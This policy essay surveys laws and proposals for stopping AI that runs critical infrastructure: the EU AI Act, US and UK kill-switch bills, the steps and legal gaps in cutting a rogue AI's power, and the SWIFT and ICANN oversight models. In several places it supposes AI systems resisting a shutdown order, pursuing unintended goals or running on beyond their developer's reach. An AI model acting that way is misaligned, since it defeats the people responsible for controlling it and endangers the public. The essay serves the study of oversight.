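An operator can normally stop its own system, and regulators in industries such as aviation can often order it to. Few laws deal with stopping an AI as such. A European Union law will require that people be able to halt certain infrastructure AI, starting in December 2027. Britain and the United States have so far only debated a general power to order an AI shut down.

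### What the EU will require of makers and operators

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Some fall on the provider, the company that makes the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For infrastructure, the deployer is the operator.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in running certain kinds of critical infrastructure.

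| Resource | Does the entry cover it? |
|---|---|
| Electricity, gas, heating and water supply | Yes |
| Road traffic | Yes |
| Cloud computing, data centres and domain-name services | Yes, as "critical digital infrastructure", but not the internet's root name servers |
| Satellite internet | Unclear: public communications networks count, but space infrastructure does not |
| Payment messaging between banks | No |
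| Air traffic and railways | No; other EU laws govern their safety |

Much of today's automation would fall outside the Act, because the preamble excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. That probably excludes Starlink's fixed collision threshold and Amazon's address automation.

The term "safety component" is also hard to apply because the Act's preamble describes it more narrowly than the formal definition does. The preamble describes a part that protects people or equipment but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a water-pressure monitor or a fire alarm in a cloud-computing centre. On that reading, an AI that warns about water pressure is high-risk, but one that sets it might not be. The formal definition also includes any component whose failure would endanger health, safety or property.

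A 2026 amendment tried to clarify which AI systems count as safety components. According to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), AI used only for purposes such as efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that schedules releases from a reservoir above a town would probably qualify, even if its maker sold it as a way to earn more from hydropower, while one that only reduces pumping costs probably would not. Companies will have an incentive to describe their systems as serving only efficiency or convenience.

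Article 14 tells providers how to design a high-risk system. The people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

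For infrastructure, the most important words in the stop provision of the EU AI Act (Article 14) are "safe state". An off switch that leaves a dam's gates closed during a storm would not meet that requirement. The article does not require a human in the loop, because oversight measures need only match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The one exception is AI that identifies people at a distance, such as by matching faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not require similar confirmation before an AI system floods farmland.

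Article 26 requires the operator to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The operator must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk, it must tell the provider and the national authority and suspend use.

If an AI controls the pressure in a city's water pipes, its maker has to supply a stop procedure that leaves the pumps at a safe setting. The water company has to put someone on duty who knows how to use it. If that person must first get a director's permission, the company has arguably not given them the authority that Article 26 requires. The duty to suspend use is harder to meet, because the company can't suspend the AI if it can't supply water without it. The Act therefore gives operators a legal reason to maintain a way of running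 without the AI, but doesn't require them to practise doing so.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. It set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as lifts. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's note, attributes the delay partly to problems with technical standards.

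Systems already on the market get a larger concession. According to Orrick, a system sold before 2 December 2027 has to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This matters more for infrastructure than for most products, because a private grid company may keep a control system for 20 years. If it installs an AI in November 2027, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 will apply until someone substantially modifies the system. How long such systems stay exempt will therefore depend largely on whether regulators treat replacing the underlying AI model as a substantial modification, as they surely should.

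### Does the Act say what good oversight is?

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, object that the Act assumes human oversight works without giving evidence or clearly defining the requirements. The Act leaves the definition to standards bodies. They share another scholar's worry that a human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell", included to satisfy a rule but unable to exercise judgement.

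Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight, which the Act treats as one. Control prevents failures, either through limits set beforehand or through intervention as the system runs. Oversight sets policy, or reviews what happened and corrects it. It can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control. An engineer who reads a water network's logs a month later is overseeing the network, but cannot stop a flood that way while it is happening. Manheim and Homewood want operators to document whether they rely on control or oversight, and to give a substantive argument that it works in the system as built.

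The criticism is only partly fair to Article 14, which lists what a supervisor must be able to do but sets no test of whether they can do it. A provider doesn't have to show how quickly the stop procedure works or how many errors a supervisor catches. European trading rules, by contrast, require an alert within five seconds. Telling supervisors about automation bias is also a weak remedy, because people in the experiments on AI agents often approved harmful actions.

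Defenders of the Act can reply that a single time limit would be absurd, because one law has to cover both software that ranks job applicants and software that protects a power station. Technical standards can be more specific. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are responsible for writing them, but in July 2026 DLA Piper still described standards on human oversight as "expected".

Once the EU lists one of these standards in its Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the requirements it covers, so a weak standard could be worse than a late one. A useful standard for infrastructure would require the provider to state how long each dangerous action takes to cause harm, and to demonstrate that a normal night shift can stop the system within that time.

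### Montana's missing clause

Montana's Right to Compute Act became law in April 2025. The original bill required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to people within a reasonable time, but legislators removed that duty. The Act as passed requires only a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, and the operator can write it after the AI has gone into service.

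A good policy might well include a way to return control to humans, but an operator could comply without one. Although the deleted clause was vague about what counts as a reasonable time, an inspector could have tested it by asking the operator to switch the AI off.

The rest of the Act makes it harder for Montana's government to order a stop. Any state restriction on the lawful private use of computers must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Public safety would normally be such an interest, so a well-founded emergency order should survive. But officials would have to defend the order's scope, and a broad order, such as one closing an entire data centre because of one customer's AI, would be easier to challenge.

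### What industry regulators can already stop

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how quickly governments can stop an automated system when the law is clear. The day after the Ethiopian Airlines crash of 10 March 2019, China's aviation regulator ordered Chinese airlines to stop flying the aircraft. The EU's regulator followed on 12 March and the American one on 13 March. All three already had authority over the aircraft, so they could act without first going to court or needing a law about software. Grounding the aircraft also stopped MCAS, the conventional automation on board.

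Airlines also had other planes, so the order cost money but did not cut off an essential service. A water regulator would have a harder choice. American law lets the Environmental Protection Agency issue emergency orders when contamination threatens a public water supply and local authorities have not acted. If an AI began adding too much chlorine, the agency could presumably order the water company to take back control, although the law does not mention AI.

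The EU AI Act provides a more general but slower route. If a national authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can order the company to correct or withdraw the system, and may allow up to 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its country. The 2026 amendment gives this work to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, when one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, with exceptions that include finance, according to DLA Piper. The AI Office can inspect companies, demand access to their systems and impose penalties. These powers suit a product with a persistent defect but are too slow to stop a system that is already opening a dam's gates.

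China's emergency powers are broader than those of the United States. Under its Emergency Response Law, authorities can control the supply of electricity, gas and water in a particular area when an incident threatens public security. Its Cybersecurity Law lets them temporarily restrict communications in a region if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Officials could probably use both powers against an AI system, although neither was designed for that. They could act faster than American officials, but an independent court would be less likely to correct a mistaken order.

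### Could American officials cut the power?

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could stop a dangerous AI both quickly and lawfully by cutting its electricity. This conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous AI on computers that officials can identify. In a catastrophe, officials might disregard the legal obstacles.

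They describe six steps, from the least to the most drastic. Private companies control most of them.

| Step | Who can take it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The AI's developer or deployer | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
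| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it from networks | Internet carriers, exchange points and the firms that host its computers | Many companies must act, under laws that are unsuitable or untested |
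| 6. Disconnect the facility from the grid | The electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

The third step can fail for purely contractual reasons. In the white paper's example, a mid-sized company licenses a powerful model, adapts it and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. The licence restricts what the company may build and sell, but gives the original developer no means of switching the adapted system off, even if the developer is willing to help.

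If the companies won't act, Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route, where a judge could order the data centre's operator to shut it down. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that power grid rules don't provide for an urgent need to disconnect an industrial customer, or for an emergency caused by what a computer is doing to people thousands of miles away. Grid operators can cut off customers to save the grid, but a data centre that draws power steadily may pose no danger to it.

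Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the best-known federal emergency power over electricity, is mainly for keeping plants running. It lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections and the generation of power. *The President and the Power Grid* (Klass and Owen, 2026) describes how the department used it to keep open an ageing coal plant its utility had planned to close, which cost over $100 million within months. A later provision allows emergency orders when the president declares that something such as a malicious electronic attack endangers the grid. This provision might apply to an AI that attacked power companies, but is unlikely to apply to one that attacked hospitals.

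Even a lawful disconnection might not stop the computers. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and continued on backup power. Governments have come to rely on this backup power. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy told data centres on the East Coast to use their own generators during a heatwave (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). It expected them to keep working while the grid power they gave up went to air conditioning.

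Suppose a judge takes 12 hours to issue an order, the electricity company disconnects the site an hour later, and the generators have fuel for 48 hours. The AI could run for 61 hours after officials went to court. An order addressed to the data centre's operator, covering both the grid supply and the generators, would be much better than one addressed to the electricity company.

### How serious is the gap?

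A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if the harm would otherwise be immediate and irreparable. In April 2011 the Justice Department used such an order against Coreflood, a criminal network of infected computers, to replace the servers that controlled the network and send the malicious program a command to stop. The program was conventional software that had been spreading for years, so the government had time to prepare its case. The government also needs a legal claim against whoever receives the order, and a data centre that only rents out space may have broken no law.

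The gap is also smaller for infrastructure than for an AI that nobody admits to running. Colgan and colleagues exclude ordinary system failures because those systems have owners whom officials can order to act. An AI that manages a water network normally has such an owner, a licensed water company. The regulator can order the company to disconnect the AI from the valves while leaving the data centre's computers on. Cutting the data centre's power would be a poor substitute because it could also stop other customers' systems and leave the water network without a controller.

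Governments could secure some of these powers in advance by contract. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk*, a guide for American local governments, recommends that cities approve a data centre's energy supply only if they keep the right to reduce or temporarily cut it in an emergency such as a heatwave. A city could extend the clause to cover emergencies caused by dangerous AI, and to cover the site's generators. A company that agreed to this in exchange for its permit would find it harder to object later, but existing data centres already have their permits.

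### Bills that would create a power to stop

Two members of the US Congress have proposed giving the federal government direct power to stop the largest AI systems. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced the bill in July in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would require developers of these systems to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down altogether. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

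The order would require a "covered incident". That includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and an AI pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. An AI that disobeyed its operator while running critical infrastructure could meet the last test even if nobody had died.

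The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. A mistaken order could therefore last a week before the government reviewed it. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, so 25 days of the maximum fine would equal a year of that income for the smallest of them, though the largest developers could pay it for much longer.

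The bill is a poor fit for infrastructure. It applies to companies that offer their AI to others, so if a grid company used a supplier's model internally, the supplier would receive the order and the grid company would not. Stopping the model could also stop every other customer's system. However, the bill tells the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when setting requirements, and it suggests moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

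The bill also gives companies 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary can't order a stop without knowing something is wrong, and an AI could do a great deal of damage in 15 days. A separate bill from Lieu's co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, would shorten this to seven days (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch*, 2026). The EU AI Act will allow providers only two days when the incident is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

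In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel told the House of Commons in June 2026 that the country lacked "the sovereign capability to pull the plug" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). Sobel's proposed amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let ministers acquire the power to shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, and would have to report to Parliament within seven days.

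Sobel's amendment covers practical matters that the American bill mostly leaves to later rules. Data centres would need equipment for carrying out an order, a secure channel for receiving it and regular exercises. After a shutdown, they could not restart until they had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would do it, a criticism that fits the American bill better than Sobel's amendment.

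Sobel may also have overstated the problem, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already lets British ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, including disruption of water, energy or communications. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. But the power is poorly suited to stopping a system in an emergency, because ministers must first draft regulations and no government has used it, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

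In September, the British government rejected the idea of a kill switch for dangerous AI. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC, the government reasoned that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. That argument is reasonable for a model that criminals could use from abroad but bad for an AI that runs British water pumps, because disconnecting the AI from the pumps would end the danger to the water supply wherever its computers were.

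The government has since moved some way towards its critics. In October the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. The government then proposed a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Of the six kinds of authority, Britain would gain more power to see but would still lack the power to shut down.

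### A right to override for residents

All these arrangements leave the decision to companies or officials. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes that residents share in that decision. People who lose power or wait at a crossing may notice an unfair pattern that an operator's screens don't show. European law gives them little help. Under the AI Act, anyone can complain to an authority, but the Act's right to an explanation of decisions excludes infrastructure.

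The proposal has three levels:

- A duty engineer can stop the system for up to four hours when there is an immediate danger.
- A city official can pause it for up to 72 hours when it becomes too unfair, inaccessible or unreliable.
- A standing board that includes residents can suspend it for up to 30 days when the harm is serious, persistent or built into the system.

At each level the system goes into a fallback that engineers have tested beforehand. Measurements determine when someone may act. One of them, the disparity ratio, compares how much two groups suffer in proportion to what they need:

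D = (power a group loses ÷ its demand) / (power everyone else loses ÷ their demand).

If older residents lose 6% of the power they need and everyone else loses 5%, D is 1.2, the suggested threshold.

Mushkani tested the idea in three computer simulations. In the first, a power shortage forced a city to cut 76.5 megawatt-hours over a day. The ordinary controller took 49.7 of these from customers with medical or accessibility needs, while the fallback took 14.2. D fell from 5.61 to 0.69, but everyone else's losses more than doubled. In the second, an override at a community centre spared older visitors two hours of cold and used 77 more kilowatt-hours. In the third, the typical wait for pedestrians fell from 90 to 56 seconds, while the average delay for vehicles rose by six seconds.

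These results are more informative about the fallbacks than about residents. The data were invented, and the ordinary power controller gave the vulnerable group less weight from the start, so a fairer rule was bound to look better. Software applied the overrides, and no board had to weigh evidence, resist pressure or decide when to restart the system. City staff and community groups helped design the measurements but did not endorse the thresholds.

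The proposal's best feature is that every stop expires, whereas the American bill and Sobel's amendment set no time limit on an order. The proposal's weakness is the 30-day suspension, which is safe only if the fallback can run that long. A traffic light can follow a fixed timetable for 30 days, but a water network in a drought may not be able to.

### Who should be able to trigger a stop?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Proposals for kill switches differ widely on these questions.

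| Proposal | Who decides | When | What limits the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident | Review by the Secretary, then a court |
| Sobel's amendment | A government minister | On reasonable belief that there is a catastrophic risk | Report to Parliament; a court can review enforcement |
| Right to override | An engineer, a city official or a board with residents | When danger or unfairness crosses a threshold | Expiry after 4 hours, 72 hours or 30 days |

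Giving more people the power to stop the system makes it less likely that everyone will miss an emergency, but more likely that someone will stop the system needlessly. If each of five independent bodies had a 2% chance of ordering a needless stop in a given year, and a 30% chance of missing a real emergency, the chance of at least one needless stop that year would be about 10%, and the chance that all five would miss an emergency would be about 0.2%.

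| Who can stop the system | Needless stop in a year | Chance of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 2% | 30% |
| Any one of the five | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| Any two who agree | 0.4% | 3.1% |

Requiring two bodies to agree does better on both counts than trusting one, provided they judge independently and there is time for a second opinion.

The authority required to stop an AI system should therefore depend on how much harm a needless stop would do. Switching to a tested fallback for four hours does little harm and is easy to undo, so a duty engineer or the industry's regulator should be able to order it alone. Shutting down a model that utilities in many countries use, or cutting power to a data centre, could cause an emergency, so two bodies should have to agree to it. At least one of them should know what depends on the system, because a homeland-security official may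 understand the AI very well without knowing which towns would lose their water.

Governments can also misuse the power to stop an AI system. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) transcribes a June debate in which the MP Chi Onwurah cited a recent American decision to withdraw foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Whatever the reasons for that decision, it shows that a government can cut off people abroad by acting on a developer, without cutting the power. An independent court should be able to review any such order soon after it takes effect, since waiting for a court to review it first would defeat its purpose in a real emergency.

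Residents are poorly placed to make decisions within minutes, but they can often judge better than a minister whether a system has treated them fairly over a year. They should be able to force a prompt public review, and to suspend the system where a fallback has already been shown to last. If the top floors of a housing block lose water every evening, the people there will know before the regulator does, and the operator should have to answer them within days.

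## Who supervises a system that serves every country?

No world body supervises the two utilities that come closest to serving every country. Belgium's central bank oversees SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks, in consultation with other central banks. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, manages the internet's root zone, the master list of top-level domains. Groups that represent the internet's users and companies can reject ICANN's budget or remove its board. Neither arrangement was designed for an AI, since SWIFT's network is conventional automation and people check changes to the root zone. But in both cases, people had to decide who may give orders to a system that rival governments depend on.

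### How central banks supervise SWIFT

SWIFT carried 11.9 billion messages in 2023 for about 11,800 institutions in more than 200 countries, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024). It doesn't hold or move money, so the rules for banks and payment systems don't apply to it. But many large payment systems would struggle without it, and the central banks of the G10, a group of eleven wealthy countries, have overseen it together since 1998. The National Bank of Belgium leads the oversight because SWIFT is a Belgian company, and four groups divide the work.

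| Group | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Group | Specialists from the G10 central banks | Examines SWIFT's operations and cyber security |
| Oversight Group | Senior G10 officials | Decides what to examine and what to recommend |
| Executive Group | G10 officials | Takes the recommendations to SWIFT's board and managers |
| Oversight Forum | The G10 and central banks from other large economies | Discusses findings and priorities |

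SWIFT's own account of its oversight lists the central banks of China, India, Brazil and Russia as members of the forum. They receive information there, but the Oversight Group makes the decisions.

The overseers read SWIFT's board papers, security audits and incident reports, and a team at the National Bank follows its work every day. In 2023 central-bank staff spent a week interviewing SWIFT's employees about how the company manages risks from its suppliers. SWIFT also helps the overseers identify which of its internal documents are relevant to a question. This is practical because nobody else knows the files as well, but an overseer who relies on that help may never learn of a document that SWIFT overlooked.

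Until 2026 the overseers' main tool was moral suasion, meaning they made recommendations and relied on SWIFT to follow them. The arrangement rested on a protocol between SWIFT and the National Bank, and separate memoranda between the National Bank and each of the other central banks. It probably helped that banks own SWIFT and central banks have plenty of influence over banks.

The worst known fraud involving SWIFT's messages began outside its network. In 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank, sent payment instructions that looked genuine and stole $81 million. SWIFT then introduced a programme requiring its users to meet security standards, which the overseers regularly review. SWIFT told them that no customer had reported an incident with a fraudulent message since the start of 2021. An overseer of a global AI would likewise have to check the organisations that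 send it instructions, because the AI could carry out a forged request without malfunctioning.

### What the Belgian law adds

For more than 25 years, Belgium relied on persuasion to oversee SWIFT before deciding that it needed legal support. *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten* (Van den Heuvel, 2024), the bill that became the new law, argued that oversight based on goodwill had reached its limits for some financial infrastructure. *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (Versluys, 2025) gives three reasons for the change: SWIFT was using more off-the-shelf technology, it was offering more services in competition with other companies, and world politics had become less stable.

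The Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2025) adopted a text under the same title, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies in full to any messaging company in Belgium that handles at least a billion financial messages a year, once the National Bank has notified the company. SWIFT handles about 12 billion a year.

The National Bank can now demand any information it needs, inspect SWIFT's offices and read the minutes of its meetings. SWIFT must report a major incident on the day it happens, whereas the American AI Kill Switch bill allows 15 days. Every year SWIFT must also test its plans for keeping the service going, and at least every three years it must run a simulated attack on its live systems.

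If SWIFT breaks the law or threatens the stability of international payments, the National Bank first sets a deadline for putting things right. If SWIFT misses it, the National Bank can:

- fine it up to €50,000 a day, to a maximum of €2.5 million;
- appoint a special commissioner, whose written consent the company then needs for its decisions;
- replace its managers;
- suspend or ban all or part of its business.

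In an extreme emergency, it can take the last three steps without setting a deadline. It can also separately fine SWIFT up to 10% of its yearly turnover.

The power to appoint a commissioner is the most useful of these. A full suspension would stop an average of about 48 million messages a day, so the National Bank could hardly order one without causing the crisis the law is meant to prevent. A commissioner puts a human in the loop for the company's decisions while the messages keep flowing. A regulator of a global AI could similarly appoint a commissioner who must approve every change to the system's operating limits.

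Other countries gained no new authority. Belgium may make only non-binding agreements with foreign central banks. It must consult them before issuing rules or guidance on SWIFT, but the law doesn't require it to do so before suspending SWIFT. The Federal Reserve can try to persuade the National Bank of Belgium but can't overrule it.

Versluys expected SWIFT's formal designation only in 2026, so there has been little time to test the new powers. One early effect is the separate board that the law requires to supervise SWIFT's managers. SWIFT's *Supervisory Board Nominations* reports that shareholders approved the board's members in June 2026, subject to regulatory approval in October. Independent directors will chair the board's four committees, including those for risk and technology.

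### Sanctions and neutrality

SWIFT describes itself as neutral, and its overseers have tried to stay out of politics. In June 2006 newspapers revealed that the US Treasury had been obtaining SWIFT's records by subpoena to trace terrorists' money. The National Bank of Belgium's *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006) said that the matter lay outside the central banks' oversight, which covered only financial stability, and that they had no authority to approve or prohibit SWIFT's compliance with the subpoenas.

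That was probably correct, but it left the most controversial use of the system without an international overseer. The EU and the United States added oversight by treaty in 2010. Europol, the EU's police agency, now checks each American request for European data. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the European Commission, can block a search that breaks the treaty's terms.

Sanctions raised a harder problem, because governments wanted SWIFT to cut off particular countries' banks.

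| Date | What SWIFT did | Who made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions | The EU |
| October 2014 | Refused calls to disconnect Russian and Israeli institutions | SWIFT |
| November 2018 | Suspended some Iranian banks | SWIFT, after an American warning |
| March and June 2022 | Disconnected designated Russian and Belarusian institutions | The EU |
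| March and July 2025 | Disconnected more Russian institutions | The EU |

When SWIFT announced in 2012 that it was disconnecting banks, its chief executive called this an "extraordinary and unprecedented step" (SWIFT, 2012). Two years later, Finextra's *Swift bemoans pressure to cut off Russia and Israel from network* quoted the company as insisting that it had no authority to decide on sanctions and would not disconnect anyone because of political pressure.

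The events of November 2018 are hard to reconcile with that position. The United States had restored its sanctions on Iran, but the EU had not. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) reported that Washington had warned SWIFT that it could itself face sanctions, while an EU law was meant to stop it from complying. SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks' access, citing the stability and integrity of the global financial system. It still says it based the decision on its own economic assessment. That explanation helped SWIFT legally, because admitting that it was obeying American sanctions might have put it in breach of the EU law.

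The new Belgian law would make it harder to take such a step without explanation. SWIFT must now publish non-discriminatory criteria for using its service and procedures for suspending users who no longer meet them. If it refuses someone access, it must give written reasons based on a risk analysis.

Under clear orders from the EU, SWIFT disconnected seven Russian institutions on 12 March 2022, 11 days after the regulation that named them, and the two later rounds that year also took 11 days (SWIFT, 2022). By the end of the year, messages sent to Russia over SWIFT's main service had fallen by 55% and messages from Russia by 60%, according to Financial Forum (2023), though other sanctions caused part of the fall. Russia had begun building its own messaging system in 2014, when there were first calls to disconnect the country from SWIFT.

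SWIFT can hardly treat every country alike, because it has to obey the law of the place where it is incorporated. The same would be true of an AI that allocated water or electricity among several countries. If its host government ordered it to cut off a neighbour, the engineers who oversee its safety might have no more say than the central banks that oversee SWIFT had over sanctions. Before they connect to such a system, the countries that will rely on it should therefore agree on a minimum supply that no government may withdraw, and on who may hear a complaint. A determined host could still break the treaty, so each country would also need a fallback of its own.

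### How the United States gave up the root zone

Until 2016 the US Department of Commerce authorised every change to the root zone. If France wanted to move its .fr domain to new servers, its request went to ICANN, which checked it and passed it to the department. Officials there confirmed that ICANN had followed its procedures, and the company Verisign then made the change. The department described this step as largely clerical, but other governments disliked one country having that role.

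The United States also had informal influence. In 2005 the Department of Commerce asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a proposed domain for pornography, and ICANN's board later rejected the application. In 2010 an independent panel found that the board had not applied ICANN's policies neutrally. The panel's ruling was not binding, but ICANN approved the domain the following year.

In March 2014 the department announced that it would give up its role, provided that no government or intergovernmental organisation took it over. Opponents in Congress argued that the transfer would let authoritarian governments censor the internet. Four American states sued, but a federal judge refused to block the transfer, and the government's contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016.

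Power over ICANN passed to an "Empowered Community" of five groups. One group represents all the world's governments together. The other four represent regional internet-address registries, the managers of country domains, the organisations concerned with generic domains such as .com, and individual internet users.

| Power | Support needed from the five groups | Has the community used it? |
|---|---|---|
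| Approve a change to ICANN's fundamental bylaws | Three, with no more than one objecting | Yes, first in 2017 |
| Remove a director whom ICANN's nominating committee chose | Three, with no more than one objecting | No known case |
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | Four, with no more than one objecting | No known case |
| Remove the whole board except the chief executive | Four, with no more than one objecting | No known case |

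The community can also begin a process that could move the root-zone work to another organisation, but it has never done so. A full challenge to a budget can take about ten weeks, because the groups need time to petition, hold a public forum and vote.

The strongest powers have never been used, which is weak evidence that they work. A board that knows it can be removed may behave better, so the power to remove it can work without being used. But the five groups might also never be able to agree to use their powers. Under ICANN's rules, a caretaker budget takes effect if the community rejects the proposed one, and an interim board takes over if the community removes the directors. These fallbacks would give the groups less reason to fear using their powers.

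ICANN is still subject to American law. In 2020 it blocked the sale of the organisation that runs .org to a private-equity firm, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to reject the sale. An American court could in theory order ICANN to take away a country's domain. In August 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let people who had won damages against Iran seize .ir, partly because doing so would harm others who depended on the domain.

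The clearest test of ICANN's neutrality came in 2022, in the same weeks as SWIFT's, when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains, including .ru. ICANN refused within days, saying that its job was to keep the internet working and that it had no power to impose sanctions. But ICANN had received only a request from a government at war, whereas SWIFT had received a binding order from the EU. The refusal is therefore good evidence that ICANN can resist political pressure, but it is weak evidence of how ICANN would respond to an order from a court or its own government.

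### Fourteen key-holders

The root zone also has a technical safeguard. A forger who sent out a false copy could redirect traffic anywhere, so Verisign attaches a digital signature that other computers can check. Those computers accept Verisign's signing keys only because ICANN has signed them with a master key. ICANN keeps the master key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia, and uses it about four times a year in a ceremony that it broadcasts online.

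Each site has seven "crypto officers", volunteers from several countries who don't work for ICANN. Each holds the physical key to a deposit box, which contains a smart card. A ceremony works in five steps:

1. ICANN's staff, none of whom can do it alone, open the secure room and the safes.
2. At least three of the site's seven officers unlock their boxes and take out their cards.
3. The three cards together activate the device that holds the master key.
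4. The device signs the keys that Verisign will use over the next three months.
5. Staff and officers return everything to the safes, and witnesses sign the record.

The officers protect the master key from misuse, but they don't decide what the root zone contains. A few of them also couldn't shut down the internet by refusing to attend. Each site needs three of its seven officers, so blocking one site would take five refusals, and ICANN could then use the other. Blocking both would take ten of the fourteen officers. Even then, ICANN could drill open the boxes, and the existing signatures might not expire for weeks.

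ICANN has had to rely on that margin. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony by four days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic kept the officers from travelling. Several sent their keys to ICANN in tamper-evident bags and watched remotely as staff performed the ceremony, which produced nine months of signatures instead of three. The service was not interrupted, but for that day the staff held keys that outsiders were supposed to hold. Designers of shared controls should decide beforehand how the key-holders can take part if they can't travel.

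Key-sharing suits rare actions that people can schedule months ahead. It could prevent any single government from secretly changing a global AI's operating limits, but it would be far too slow for stopping the AI in an emergency.

### How the voting rule changes a shared power to stop

Suppose five overseers in different countries share the power to stop such a system. Each recognises a real emergency 90% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of reviews when nothing is wrong. If they judge independently, the chance that at least k of the five vote to stop is the sum, for every j from k to 5, of

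(number of ways to choose j overseers from 5) × p^j × (1 − p)^(5−j),

where p is 0.90 in an emergency and 0.05 otherwise. The last column in the table shows what happens if each overseer also has a one-in-five chance of being unreachable, which lowers p in an emergency to 0.72.

| Who must agree | Real emergency stopped | Needless stop at each review | Real emergency stopped if overseers may be unreachable |
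|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.999% | 23% | 99.8% |
| A majority (three) | 99.1% | 0.1% | 86% |
| All five | 59% | Almost none | 19% |

If the overseers hold one review a month, letting any one of them stop the system would cause two or three needless stops a year, while requiring a majority would cause about one in 72 years. Requiring unanimity would almost eliminate needless stops but miss about four emergencies in ten, even when every overseer responds. On these figures, a majority is the best of the three rules. ICANN's rule for removing its board, which requires support from at least four of five, would catch about 92% of emergencies and almost never cause a needless stop. The rule seems reasonable for removing a board, where the decision can wait ten weeks, but less so for stopping a dam's controller.

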